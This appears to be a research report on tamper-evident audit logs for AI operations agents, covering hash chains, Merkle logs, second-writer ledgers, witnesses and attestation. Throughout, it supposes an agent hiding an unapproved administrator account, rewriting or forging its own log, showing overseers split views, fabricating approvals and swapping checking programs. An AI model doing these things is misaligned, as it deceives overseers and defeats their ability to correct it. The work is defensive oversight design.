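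Nitro, a system by Zhao and colleagues, uses a key to tag each event as it happens, then immediately replaces the key. It does this in the kernel, the core of the operating system, using eBPF, a Linux feature that checks small programs for safety before running them there. By the time an intruder has administrator rights, the key for the incriminating entry no longer exists. The tagged entry can then wait in memory. With the settings the researchers chose, Nitro moves entries out of the kernel about once a second. An intruder could destroy the waiting entries, but an auditor would notice that they were missing.

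Nitro keeps one running tag for each processor core and saves an encrypted copy of it from time to time. The encryption prevents an intruder from passing off an old tag as the latest. An auditor who finds tampering can use the copies to work out how much of the log is intact, which isn't possible with a single tag for the whole log. In tests based on two published attacks, repeated 20 times, the auditor always detected the changes and recovered the unmodified part of the log.

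Tagging every event immediately takes processor time, and an overloaded logger drops entries. Zhao and colleagues measured the losses in seven stress tests:

| System | Tamper-evident | Log data lost |
|---|---|---|
| QuickLog2 | Yes | 31–98% |
| eAudit | No | 0–5% |
| eAudit with Nitro's tagging added | Yes | 10–52% |
| Nitro | Yes | 0–2% |

QuickLog2, the best earlier system of this kind, also increased processor time by between 16 and 895 per cent. Nitro's overhead was 10 to 25 times lower under stress and 2 to 10 times lower with ordinary applications such as a web browser. The lost entries seem more important than the speed. An agent that can run thousands of commands can make a machine busy, and a log that drops nine tenths of its entries when that happens is of little use to an investigator, however well it protects the rest. The third row also shows the risk of adding cryptography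 to an existing logger.

However, Zhao and colleagues assume that the intruder starts without administrator rights and can't read the kernel's memory before getting them. The firm's agent has those rights from its first day, so it can read the current key at any time and doesn't need to win a race against the logger. Nitro would still help the firm against an outside attacker or a sub-agent with an ordinary account.

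Hardware can protect a log from an administrator too. HardLog and OmniLog send events to a separate small computer whose storage the server can't rewrite, and make the server wait until the events arrive. SGX-Log and Custos run part of the logging in a sealed area of an Intel processor that even privileged software can't tamper with. NoDrop uses another Intel feature to isolate the memory that holds the log.

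These systems shorten or eliminate the interval but add overhead. NoDrop's overhead was on average more than ten times Nitro's, and up to 25 times in the worst cases, though NoDrop guarantees that it loses no entries. Zhao and colleagues consider special hardware impractical for general use and for cloud servers. That is fair for most organisations, but the hardware is easiest to justify for an operations agent, because the agent can get at any secret that software holds on a machine it administers. Zhao and colleagues also concede that software like Nitro can't stop an attacker from wiping the disk, and suggest pairing it with storage that nobody can rewrite.

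### Logs for agents in particular

A log of system events may show that a program opened a file, but not which instruction led the agent to open it. Several designs from 2026 therefore record the agent's own actions, such as tool calls and requests for approval, and protect those records with the methods above. Few products do this yet. Seyedkazemi Ardebili (2026), in *NovaFabric*, read the official documentation of eleven commercial and open-source tools for tracing agents and found that none made its stored traces tamper-evident.

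The Agent Flight Recorder uses nearly everything described so far. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, define a record with eight parts:

- the action the model proposed
- the rules that allowed or blocked it
- any human approval
- the command that actually ran
- its effects
- the material the agent had read
- the versions of the software involved
- any other agent that delegated the task.

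If the firm's agent created an unexplained account, the officer could use such a record to trace the account to the support ticket that led to it. The recorder leaves out the model's reasoning, partly because model providers may forbid logging it.

The recorder links these records in a hash chain, groups them into Merkle trees of 100, and chains the heads of the trees together. It then publishes each head on a public blockchain, where the operator can't withdraw it. Bindschaedler and colleagues tested edits and deletions at ten positions in a log of 10,000 events. The hash chain alone detected nine of the ten edits and nine of the ten deletions. It missed changes to the final entry because no later entry could reveal them, but the Merkle trees detected those too. Only the published heads exposed a fork, in which the operator keeps two different versions of the history.

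The 90 per cent figure is a product of the test and a poor guide to real attacks. In a log of 10,000 entries, a chain leaves only one entry exposed, not a tenth of them. More importantly, the test measured changes by an attacker who had not repaired the hashes. An agent that controlled the whole log could recompute a plain chain, as in the four-entry example, and the chain would then not reveal any of its changes.

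Recording an event in the tamper-evident log took about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes, compared with 20 microseconds and 272 bytes for plain logging. Both increases are small, and the added time is trivial compared with the time an agent spends waiting for a model or a server. The main choice is how often to publish to a blockchain. At one event a second, publishing every 100 events leaves up to 100 seconds of history that an attacker could still rewrite, and costs an estimated $2.30 per 100,000 events on a cheap blockchain. Publishing every ten events reduces that window to ten seconds and costs about $23. On the main Ethereum network, these options would cost roughly $6,900 and $69,000.

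Zhang (2026) starts from a different concern in *Right to History*, that people who run agents on their own computers should have a complete record of what the agents did. Every agent action must pass through PunkGo, Zhang's small trusted program, which checks whether the agent has permission, counts the action against a budget, pauses for human approval where the owner has asked for it, and adds the result to a Merkle log. PunkGo processes an action in less than 1.3 milliseconds and can handle about 400 a second. With 10,000 entries in the log, an inclusion proof is 448 bytes, which is the 14 hashes of 32 bytes each that a tree of that size requires.

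PunkGo puts the log and the permission check in one place, so an agent can't act through it without leaving an entry. But Zhang states that it does not defend against anyone with root access, the highest level of administrator rights, who could stop the program, edit its storage and rebuild the tree. It therefore suits an agent that manages someone's email from an ordinary account, but not the firm's agent, which would have root access.

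NovaFabric collects the evidence from a whole run into a single file and seals it with a signature, a timestamp and an entry in a Merkle log. Its verifier rejected all three kinds of tampering that Seyedkazemi Ardebili tried. Since the seal covers a finished session, it can't reveal changes made before sealing. Seyedkazemi Ardebili also warns that whoever holds the signing key can sign a false file, and that no later check would detect the forgery. The recorder captured every expected model call and every call made through the tool protocol it supports, but only about 65 per cent of the kinds of evidence each test scenario called for.

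| Design | What it protects | Measured cost | Where its protection stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Flight Recorder | Each action, in published batches | 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event | Entries written after an attacker takes over the machine |
| PunkGo | Each action that passes through it | Under 1.3 milliseconds per action | Anyone with root access |
| NovaFabric | A whole run, once sealed | Not comparable, as it seals runs rather than single actions | Whoever holds the signing key |

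The first two timings aren't directly comparable either, because the Agent Flight Recorder's covers only the recording, while PunkGo's covers an action's whole passage through the program. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds for a system that checks each action before it runs and keeps a tamper-evident record. These delays are small enough that speed is no longer a good reason to leave an agent's log unprotected.

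### A scale for the integrity of logs

Nian and colleagues also propose a four-level scale for how well a record resists tampering. Only two of the approaches they surveyed protected records cryptographically or made tampering evident. The last column below shows how the scale applies to a firm whose agent administers the log and everything the log depends on.

| Level | Nian and colleagues' description | What the firm's agent could still do |
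|---|---|---|
| 0: none | People can change entries without detection | Edit any entry |
| 1: append-only | The system prevents deletion and reordering | Switch off the restriction, then edit |
| 2: hash-chained | Hashes link the entries | Edit an entry and recompute the later hashes |
| 3: signed | Signatures let outsiders verify the record | Sign a forged version with the log's own key |

The scale is useful for comparing products, but it ranks mechanisms without accounting for who controls them. If the firm sends its log to an append-only store at the hosting company, and only the two principals can administer that store, the log scores 1. A signed log whose key is on the agent's server scores 3, even though the agent can use the key to rewrite the whole log. Nian and colleagues do intend a signature to let a third party verify a record without relying on the system that produced it, and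 a key the agent can use doesn't achieve that. A firm that applies the scale should therefore record who holds the key alongside the score.

They also suggest recording how long verification takes, which matters because people tend to put off a check that takes all night.

### Checking the log in time

Crosby and Wallach write that "tamper-evidence requires auditing." Even a log with perfect cryptography is no better than a text file if nobody checks it. The check also has to run on a system the agent doesn't administer, using a log head or key from outside the agent's reach. Otherwise, the auditor may only be reading a claim from the agent's own server that the log is intact.

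The officer also has to check the log before the hosting company's 30-day snapshots expire. If the officer checks once a month and the agent alters the log just after a check, the officer discovers the change when the last intact snapshot is expiring. A weekly check would leave at least 23 days to restore the log.

A failed check shows the officer that the log has changed, and perhaps roughly where, but not what the original entry was. Bindschaedler and colleagues note that if an operator loses the stored content of its records and has no copy elsewhere, the published heads prove that a log existed, but nobody can recover what was in it. An agent with something to hide might wipe the log to conceal its contents, even though the wiping would be detected. The firm therefore needs a second copy of the entries as well as a copy of the head.

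Even quick detection achieves little if the people warned don't act. Better logs would not have helped OpenAI much in June 2026, because its staff noticed the agents' activity within a day but misjudged it.

The firm can reduce this risk by deciding in advance how to respond to a failed check. For example, the officer could suspend the agent's credentials first and investigate afterwards, since going a few hours without an operations agent usually does less harm than leaving one running while it rewrites its own log. This works only if the officer can suspend the credentials without the agent's cooperation. If the agent administers the credential service and every other way of stopping it, the officer will be unable to act even on good evidence of tampering.

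## Why an unaltered log can still be incomplete

A tamper-evident log can pass every check and still omit the most important event. Suppose the firm's agent creates an administrator account at 09:05 and its harness doesn't log it. The logging program links the 09:00 login directly to the next entry it receives. All the hashes are correct, as is the log head that the security officer copied on Friday, so checking them doesn't reveal that the account's creation is missing from the log.

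The officer needs three things from a log:

- integrity: the entries have not changed since the harness wrote them
- completeness: every action has an entry
- truth: the entries match what happened.

Hash chains and signatures protect only a log's integrity. A record can still be wrong from the start if it omits an event, misstates what happened, or includes an event that never happened. If the fault occurs before the logging program computes the hash, the hash protects the faulty version. The firm's agent could cause any of these faults because it administers its own harness. An ordinary bug could also cause them.

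### Records that harnesses write about themselves

Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, investigated whether someone who wasn't present at an agent's run can check the harness's record of it. They first audited sixteen agent frameworks and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the software that ran the agent. Thirteen had nothing of the kind, and the other three had only an append-only log written by that same software. A language model made these judgements from the source code, citing a file and line for each, and a model from another company also found no framework that qualified. No person rechecked this particular result, but it fits Seyedkazemi Ardebili's finding that none of eleven tracing tools made its stored traces tamper-evident.

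The researchers then added a hash chain to the log of aider, a coding harness, and modified aider so that the log would be false from the start. In 14 runs aider left the model's reply out of the log, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The hash chain verified on all 28 records.

A harness can also lose part of a record without any sabotage. SWE-agent, a widely used research harness, accepts one tool call per turn. If the model sends three, SWE-agent rejects the reply, prompts the model for a single call, and records neither the reply nor the rejection. In one set of runs, 19 of its 28 records lacked calls the model had made. Across all five harnesses in the study, 33 of 365 unaltered records would have misled a reader, and nearly all of them came from SWE-agent.

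### How well readers detect false records

In the main experiment, Dai and colleagues ran the five harnesses on fourteen programming tasks, eight based on real production failures and six from SWE-bench Verified. Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro each drove all five harnesses, for 140 runs apiece, and GPT-5.5 drove three of them, for 84 runs. The researchers copied 115 records from the Claude runs and altered one entry in each copy. Three models, shown one record at a time, then judged whether it had been altered. Twenty people judged the same records, with three people assigned to each record and the majority deciding.

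| Reader | Altered records flagged | Clean records flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Majority of three people | 37% | 10% |

Gemini's 85 per cent detection rate is less useful when alterations are rare, as they would be in practice. If 50 of 1,000 records were altered, Gemini would flag about 43 of them along with about 400 clean ones, so fewer than one flagged record in ten would be altered. Claude would raise only about 48 false alarms but would miss half of the alterations. The researchers also deliberately made the alterations hard to spot, checking beforehand that a strong model comparing each copy with its original couldn't pick out the altered one more often than chance. Clumsier tampering would presumably be easier to detect.

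Omissions were particularly difficult to detect. When asked directly whether the aider records were faithful, Claude rejected 7 of the 14 with a missing reply, but also 5 of 13 honest ones. DeepSeek rejected 8 of 14 with a missing reply and 11 of 14 honest ones. Claude rejected all 14 records with a fabricated sentence, while DeepSeek rejected 11 of those 14, the same rate as for honest records.

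Still, the records helped the models correctly name the fault that the agent had been working on, which they did in 74 to 91 per cent of runs with the records and at most 17 per cent with the final code alone. But the models overstated how much of their evidence rested on something other than the agent's own words, such as the output of a tool. They labelled roughly 87 to 96 per cent of the passages they cited this way, but only 41 to 69 per cent qualified under a mechanical rule. An officer who asks a model to review the agent's log may therefore get a correct diagnosis stated with too much confidence.

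### Comparing two accounts

Dai and colleagues propose adding a second writer, a component outside the harness's control that keeps its own record of the run. Theirs kept a ledger at two places that a harness can't avoid. It recorded every request and reply at the connection to the model, and every program started and every file changed in the environment where the agent acted.

A program then compares the ledger with the harness's record in both directions. For the firm's agent, the two accounts might look like this:

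| Ledger | Harness's record | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Logs in | Logs in | Match |
| Creates an administrator account | No entry | Omission |
| Raises the alert threshold to 50 | Raises the alert threshold to 6 | Rewriting |
| No entry | Asks the security officer for approval | Fabrication |

Searching the record for each item in the ledger shows that the account is missing. The reverse search, which looks in the ledger for each entry in the record, reveals the false threshold and the invented request for approval. Each record format needs a rule of 15 to 26 lines to split it into entries, and a list of exemptions for text that the harness legitimately writes.

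On the 28 falsified aider records, the comparison found every omission and every fabrication. The researchers then tried it on altered records it had not seen before, one at a time, as an auditor would:

| Records | Alterations found | Clean records wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek runs, five harnesses | 109 of 115 | 37 of 115, or 1 of 115 with exemptions added later |
| GPT-5.5 runs, three harnesses | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
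| Later runs of the other two harnesses | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 |

The GPT-5.5 result is the most convincing because the researchers fixed all the rules before the records existed. In the DeepSeek test, they wrote some of the exemptions after reading the records, so the result of one false alarm makes the method look more accurate than it is. The zero counts cover only false reports of invented or changed entries. The comparison also found missing calls in 15 of the 84 clean records, but SWE-agent had in fact dropped those calls. Zero false alarms in 140 records is compatible with a true rate of up to about 2 per cent, or 20 per 1,000 records.

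The researchers also gave a model the rules and the ledger and asked it to add fabrications that the comparison would miss. The model found one gap, and all 35 attempts that used it succeeded. A one-line fix caught all 50 attempts in the next round but wrongly flagged 2 of 21 clean records from one harness. The method therefore needs maintenance, like any other detection rule.

Another experiment shows why the ledger has to cover the environment as well as the model. The researchers set up a harness to change failed test results to passes before they reached the model or the ledger, so the ledger recorded the false results as part of the harness's messages to the model. The ledger also recorded the test program's exit code, a number that indicates whether a program succeeded. These codes revealed the falsification in all 11 runs with a failed test to hide, and raised no alarm in 14 runs without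 falsified results.

All these tests used programming tasks of at most seven minutes. An operations agent works for months across many systems, so its two accounts would be harder to match.

### Why no analysis of the log can replace a second record

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that a better method of reading the log can't remove the need for another record. The proof concerns rules for checking a claim about an agent. Each rule takes some records and returns one of three verdicts: supported, contradicted or undecidable. A rule is sound if it returns "supported" only when the claim is true and "contradicted" only when the claim is false.

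Take the claim that the security officer approved every administrator account the agent created in March. Consider two possible histories:

1. The agent created two accounts, and the officer approved both.
2. The agent created the same two accounts and a third without approval, and the harness never recorded the third.

The log is identical in both histories, so a rule that uses only the log must return the same verdict for both. "Supported" would be wrong in the second history and "contradicted" would be wrong in the first, so a sound rule can only return "undecidable".

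Signatures, hash chains and copied log heads can't distinguish the two histories, because they would verify in both. A record from the credential service would help if the agent didn't control that service, because it would show two accounts in one history and three in the other.

One unapproved account is enough to refute the claim that there are none, provided the record of approvals is complete. Supporting the claim takes more evidence, because the officer has to rule out every unrecorded account.

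In Zhao's model, the audited party may omit actions but never invents them, and independent writers are accurate. The falsified aider records show that an audited party can invent actions. The impossibility result still holds, because inventing entries gives the audited party another way to mislead and doesn't make any claim easier to confirm. But refuting a claim would then require an independent record of the forbidden action, since the agent's own entry might be false.

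### Three messages in the log, four at the gateway

Zhao applies this to a made-up firm whose agent summarises documents and emails them. The firm says that a person approves every external email. Nobody can check this claim until the firm specifies the exact policy, the period, which records would show whether the claim is true, and who writes those records. Zhao's checkable version covers every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March. A signed-in person must have approved each email beforehand, through a permission that specifies the recipient and the attachment's hash.

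The agent logs what it sends, a separate authorisation server logs permissions, and a separate mail gateway logs every delivery. For one email, all three logs agree on the recipient and the attachment, so that email complied. For another, the agent's log contains only a confirmation from its own chat window. The gateway delivered that email, but the server has no matching permission. If the server's log is complete, this email alone disproves the claim that the agent complied throughout March.

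In another part of the case, the agent's log is signed and hash-chained, and it verifies. It lists three external emails with attachments, but the gateway shows four from the agent's account. There are at least three possible explanations:

- The agent sent the fourth email by a route that its log doesn't cover.
- The log dropped the entry.
- A person used the same account.

The server has no record of permission for the fourth email. If the agent sent it, the agent broke the policy, but if a person did, the policy didn't apply. Deciding which happened requires another record that identifies the sender, such as a gateway log of which program sent each message. The firm could also have given the agent an account that nobody else used.

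The second record was still useful, because the officer wouldn't have known from the agent's log alone that there was a fourth email to ask about.

### What a second writer requires

A second writer is useful only if every relevant action must pass through it and the agent doesn't administer it. Dai and colleagues enforced the first condition in their GPT-5.5 runs by using a network whose only exit was the logging program. No outside connection succeeded in any of the 84 runs. They also obtained the model provider's copies of all 708 model calls, and each was identical to the copy in the ledger. A provider's copies are especially useful because neither the agent nor the firm can change them.

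The firm can record its operations agent's conversation with the model more easily than it can record everything the agent causes to happen. If the model runs at an outside provider, every request leaves the firm and can be recorded on the way out. But if the agent writes a script and schedules it to run each night, the conversation contains the script but not what the script does in the following months.

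Recording the agent's effects is harder. The operations agent administers the servers where monitoring software would normally run, whereas a coding agent works in a sandbox that others can observe from outside. The firm therefore needs records from places where actions take effect but the agent has no authority, such as the hosting company, the bank or a mail gateway run by another company. It also needs to send the credential service's records directly to an outside store, by a route the agent can't change. Otherwise the agent might create a new administrator account without leaving an independent record.

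*HANSARD* (Sardianos, Pla and colleagues, 2026) proposes recorders at five points: calls to the model, calls to tools, messages between agents, writes to memory, and delegation. Each recorder numbers its entries, so if someone deletes entry 41 after capture, the jump from 40 to 42 reveals the gap. Numbering can't reveal an action that never reached a recorder, so the operator has to list the channels that the recorders don't cover before the system starts. Because a recorder is only as trustworthy as the machine it runs on, each one keeps its signing keys in protected hardware.

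### Privacy, storage and blind spots

The ledger needs modest storage. In the GPT-5.5 runs, it needed to be only 1.08 times the size of the records it checked. The version Dai and colleagues stored was 2.78 times the size of those records, because two harnesses rewrote their whole file at every step and the ledger kept each version.

Loss of privacy is probably the larger drawback. An operations agent's prompts and tool outputs may include salaries, private messages and passwords, and a second writer creates another copy of all of it. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) recommends that shared logs have the option of storing only a hash of a conversation, with the text kept elsewhere under tighter control. The entry still reveals when an interaction took place. A hash also gives little protection to data that someone can guess. Anyone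 who suspects that an entry contains one of a few thousand possible salaries can hash each of them and look for a match, unless the logging program adds a secret random value before hashing.

Zhao suggests keeping only the fields needed to check the claim. The firm might then record who created each account and when, but not the support ticket that prompted it. The officer could establish that the agent created an unapproved account but might not learn why.

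Some events can't be detected even from a full ledger. In the *Hearsay* design, the comparison doesn't check the prompts that the harness writes. The last tool output of a run never goes back to the model, so the ledger has only the program's exit code, and a change to the output's text would go undetected. No record shows what a person understood when approving an action.

### Article 12 and the draft standards

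The AI Act's record-keeping rule, set out on the European Commission's *Article 12* page, requires high-risk AI systems to technically allow the automatic recording of events throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, monitoring the system after it goes on the market, and monitoring its operation. For remote biometric identification, the article also lists minimum contents, such as the start and end of each use and the people who verified the results. Article 19, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, generally requires providers to keep the logs they control for at least six months.

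An amendment adopted in July 2026 and published on EUR-Lex set new dates for these duties. They apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I. Systems put on the market before the date that applies to them are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

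Article 12 does not specify who writes the log. A harness that recorded its own actions could satisfy that wording, even though nobody could confirm that the record was complete. The article may not apply to the firm's agent, because it covers only high-risk systems, and whether a system is high-risk depends on its use or the product it belongs to.

Several proposals for agent records are circulating at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. One of them, *Agent Action Receipts* (2026), refers to at least seven others. Most are individual drafts, which anyone can submit and which have no formal standing.

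*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) specifies a common log format with hash chaining, hashed inputs and outputs, and markers that replace deleted entries. Signatures are optional and use the agent's own key. They can expose changes made by whoever stores the log, but they can't show that the agent recorded everything. The markers allow personal data to be deleted to comply with privacy law while leaving evidence of the deletion. An auditor would still need to check that someone with the authority to do so ordered each deletion.

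In another draft, Kühlewind and Birkholz argue that an agent recording itself can't give a third party proof that is safe from later denial. In their design, outside services record each request they receive, and shared identifiers link those entries to the agent's own. This would make the two-way comparison much easier across companies, but it doesn't solve the problem of services that refuse to record honestly or operators who collude. An individual IETF draft from April 2026 calls for an independent party to hold evidence that makes omissions detectable.

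An IETF working group has adopted AIMS, a draft on agent identity that requires tamper-evident audit records. But Zhao points out that the draft's minimum fields include the action requested and not the details that determine its effect. A log could meet that minimum by recording that the firm's agent changed an alert threshold, without recording the new value.

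## Roots of trust outside the agent's authority

Comparing the agent's log with a mail gateway's log helps the security officer only if the gateway's log is accurate. The officer could check the gateway's log against a third record, but would then need a reason to trust that record. Every check relies on some program, machine or person that could be at fault, so the officer eventually has to trust something without proof. Security engineers call such a component a root of trust.

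The officer can't prove that a root is honest but can choose it carefully, mainly by ensuring that the agent has no authority over it. If the officer's log-checking program runs on a server that the agent administers, the agent could replace it with one that always reports a match, and adding more checks on the same server wouldn't help. To tamper with a program on a machine it has never administered, the agent would have to break into that machine or win over whoever runs it.

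### Thompson's compiler

*Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984) is the classic demonstration that people can easily overlook what a check depends on. A compiler translates the source code that programmers write into the binary code that a computer runs, so the code people inspect is not the code the computer runs.

Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, altered a compiler in two ways. When it compiled Unix's login program, it added a secret password that worked for any user. When it compiled a new version of itself, it added both alterations to the new version. Thompson could then delete the alterations from the compiler's source. Compiling the clean source with the altered compiler still produced an altered compiler, which still added the password to the login program. A reader would find nothing wrong in the source of either program.

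Thompson concluded, "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." Any program that handles other programs could hide the same trick, even the microcode inside a processor, and the trick is harder to find at lower levels.

The firm's officer could therefore read every line of a short log-checking program and still run a corrupted version, if the agent administers the server that compiles it. The agent wouldn't need a compiler like Thompson's, because it could swap the finished program for another. Account recovery and billing can also create hidden dependencies. The officer might keep log heads in an account with an outside storage company. If the company resets forgotten passwords by email and the agent administers the mail server, the agent can get into the account. If the agent pays the firm's bills, it could let the account lapse.

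Taken literally, Thompson's conclusion would rule out computing, since nobody writes their own compiler, operating system and microcode. His abstract suggests, more practically, that trusting the people who wrote the software may matter more. As a partial remedy, an engineer can compile the suspect compiler's source with a second, unrelated compiler, use the result to compile the same source again, and compare the final output with the suspect compiler. If the source is clean and compiling it always gives the same output, the two should be identical. The engineer still trusts something without proof, but an attacker would have to corrupt both compilers in matching ways to escape the test.

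### Publishing log heads

The least resource-intensive way to use an outside root is to send it log heads. If the firm sends a head every ten minutes and forty entries arrive each minute, the agent can rewrite up to 400 recent entries, because no head outside its reach covers them yet. Sending a head every minute reduces this to 40. A head is typically 32 bytes, so a year of heads sent every minute takes up about 17 MB. There is little reason to wait longer between heads unless publication costs money, as it does on a blockchain.

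The recipient should store the number of entries along with each head, because the beginning of a valid hash chain is itself a valid chain. Without outside information, a shortened log looks just like one that was always short. Mahaboob Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson (2026) make this point in *BioFirewall* about the log of their tool, which screens gene-editing plans made by AI agents. They also acknowledge that, in the released version, one administrator controls both the log and the program that checks it. That administrator could rewrite the log undetected until a second party holds the heads.

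An agent that can't alter a published head might still block the next one from being sent. The recipient therefore has to raise an alarm when a head is missing, and the alarm has to reach the officer by a route that the agent doesn't administer. Readers also have to check each record they use against a head. *Verifiable data structures*, a guide to the logging software Trillian, warns that a reader who never computes the proof wouldn't notice a changed record.

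Who should receive the heads depends on who needs convincing. Help Net Security's *Halo-record* describes a small open-source package that writes a hash-chained log of an agent's actions. Its author, Brian Kuan, recommends giving the entry count and the head to a party outside the operator's control, because an operator that keeps them itself can't prove anything to its customers. Kuan has an interest in saying so, since he plans to sell this as a service, but he is correct. At the firm, keeping the heads on the officer's own computer would be enough to convince the officer, provided the agent has no authority over that computer. A customer or regulator would still have to trust the firm about them.

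*AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT* (Emirdag, 2026) proposes making the outside party a formal custodian with no financial or operational interest in how the agent behaves. The custodian would check that each new record continues the chain before accepting it. Emirdag notes that the evidence would show what the operator recorded and that nobody had altered it since, but not that the recorded action was correct or legal. The draft, an individual proposal to the IETF, expired in October 2026.

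### Split views and witnesses

Even when heads are published, whoever runs the log can show different histories to different readers. Suppose the log has 1,000 entries when the agent creates an unapproved administrator account. An outside auditor compares the log with the credential service's list of accounts, so the auditor must see an entry for the new one. If the officer saw that entry, they would ask who approved the account. The agent therefore shows the auditor an entry 1,001 that records the account, and shows the officer an entry 1,001 that records a new folder. It then adds later entries to both versions as usual. Each reader receives heads that properly extend the earlier ones, so every consistency proof succeeds. The auditor and the officer would discover the deception only by comparing their heads with each other.

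Witnesses make this comparison routine. transparency.dev's *Can I Get a Witness Network* explains that a witness verifies that a log only grows, and that several witnesses together protect readers against split views. Each witness stores the last head it signed. When the log's operator presents a new head, the witness requests a consistency proof between the two and signs only if the proof is valid. Readers accept a head only if enough witnesses have signed it. A witness doesn't need to see the entries, so the firm could use outside witnesses without showing them its salaries or support tickets.

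Suppose the firm uses five witnesses and requires four signatures. Any two groups of four share at least three members, since 4 + 4 − 5 = 3. An honest witness never signs two conflicting heads, so a split view requires at least three dishonest witnesses. However, signing halts if two witnesses are absent.

In general, with n witnesses and k required signatures, a split view needs 2k − n dishonest witnesses, and n − k + 1 absences halt signing:

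| Witnesses | Signatures required | Dishonest witnesses needed for a split view | Absences that halt signing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| 5 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| 7 | 5 | 3 | 3 |

Requiring signatures from only half the witnesses gives no protection, because each half could sign a different history even if every witness is honest. Requiring five signatures from seven witnesses protects as well as requiring four from five, and signing can continue after the loss of two witnesses instead of one.

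This arithmetic assumes that the witnesses are independent. If three of the five run on servers that the firm's agent administers, the agent alone can produce a split view. A witness that restores an old backup and loses the record of its latest head could also sign a conflicting one by accident, so it counts as dishonest here. The readers' software must also count signers correctly. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-49834* (2026), a notice from Spain's cybersecurity institute, describes a flaw in a widely used library for verifying software signatures. A user could require confirmation from several logs, but the library counted entries instead of the organisations behind them, so one compromised log could satisfy the requirement. The maintainers have fixed the flaw.

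The officer and the auditor should also agree on one list of witnesses and one threshold. A contributor to the mailing list of Sigsum, a project for logging software signatures, pointed out that if a user and a monitor trust entirely separate sets of witnesses, the log could show each set a different tree without anyone noticing.

### Certificate Transparency

The largest working example of these ideas is in website security. A browser relies on a certificate to confirm that a public key belongs to a particular site. It accepts certificates from hundreds of organisations, called certificate authorities, any of which can issue a certificate for any site. Dowling, Günther and colleagues (2016) recount in *Secure Logging Schemes and Certificate Transparency* how an intruder at the Dutch authority DigiNotar obtained a valid certificate for google.com in July 2011. The certificate came to light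 only on 28 August, when large-scale interception of users in Iran was discovered.

Certificate Transparency, which Google proposed, puts certificates in public Merkle-tree logs. A certificate authority submits each certificate to a log and receives a signed promise that the log will include it within a fixed time. Monitors download the logs, check that they only grow, and look for suspicious certificates. In September 2015, Google's staff found certificates for two of its subdomains that Google had never requested, three days after the authority Thawte had issued them. Facebook's security team found two certificates that broke its internal rules, and both were revoked within hours. These successes came at companies with large security teams, and a small firm that never looks up its own name in the logs gains much less.

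Dowling and colleagues prove that if nobody can find two inputs with the same hash, a log operator can't present two sets of entries under one head, or produce a valid consistency proof for a log that has dropped old entries. They also prove that if nobody can forge the log's signature either, a dishonest monitor can't frame an honest log for leaving out an entry it promised to include. But these results don't ensure that readers exchange heads. *CTng* (Kong, 2026) describes Certificate Transparency as still vulnerable to operators who maintain parallel versions of a log.

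Nobody can force an authority to log a certificate, as Dowling and colleagues note, but an unlogged certificate is useless if browsers reject certificates that lack a log's promise to record them. The hosting company could likewise refuse any new administrator key that lacks a signed promise from an outside log. The agent could still create an unlogged key, but it wouldn't work at the hosting company, so the log would be close to complete for this kind of action. The same rule on the firm's own servers would achieve little, because the agent could switch it off.

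### Measured boot and attestation

Heads and witnesses protect what the logging program has written. The officer may also want to know whether the logging program on a server is the approved one. The server's own report is no use, since the agent administers the server and could make it report anything. Measured boot gets this information from a chip instead.

The chip contains a register, a small piece of storage that returns to zero only when the machine restarts. Whenever the machine is about to run a new component during start-up, the component already running first computes a hash of the new one, called its measurement. The chip then updates the register:

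new = H(old ‖ measurement)

Code fixed in the hardware measures the firmware before starting it. The firmware measures the boot loader, the boot loader measures the core of the operating system, and so on. With invented short hashes, a start-up might look like this:

| Component about to run | Measurement | Register afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None (machine has just restarted) | | 00 |
| Firmware | 5e | H(00 ‖ 5e) = a1 |
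| Boot loader | 90 | H(a1 ‖ 90) = 3c |
| Operating-system core | 27 | H(3c ‖ 27) = f8 |
| Logging program | b4 | H(f8 ‖ b4) = 6d |

If the agent has replaced the logging program, the program's measurement is no longer b4 and the register doesn't end at 6d. The replacement can misreport anything once it is running, but by then its own measurement is already in the register. The register uses the same formula as a hash chain, but software can only add to it. Software can't set the register to a chosen value or feasibly find a further measurement that would bring it back to 6d.

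The officer reads the register through attestation, in three steps:

1. The officer's verification program sends the chip a new random number, called a challenge.
2. The chip signs the register's value together with the challenge, using a key that should never leave the hardware.
3. The program checks the signature, the manufacturer's certificate for the key and the challenge, and compares the register with the expected value.

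The challenge has to be fresh because the agent could otherwise save a report from before it changed the software and resend it every day. The certificate shows that the key belongs to a genuine chip. The root of trust therefore consists of the chip, its fixed code and the company that made it.

A good report can still miss tampering. The register records what the machine loaded, so it doesn't show changes an administrator may be able to make to a program in memory afterwards. It also covers only what somebody chose to measure. If the measurements include the monitoring program but not its settings file, the agent can raise every alert threshold without affecting the report. Each software update also changes the expected value, so somebody has to approve a new one. If the agent both installs the updates and supplies the list of expected values, the comparison is worthless.

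A report can also be genuine but come from the wrong machine, because an altered server might forward the challenge to an unaltered one and return that server's answer. In *TEE Anchor*, Sakurai (2026) treats this relay as one of the main threats to attestation. The verifier needs to know which machine should be answering, as well as what software it should be running.

### Trusted execution environments

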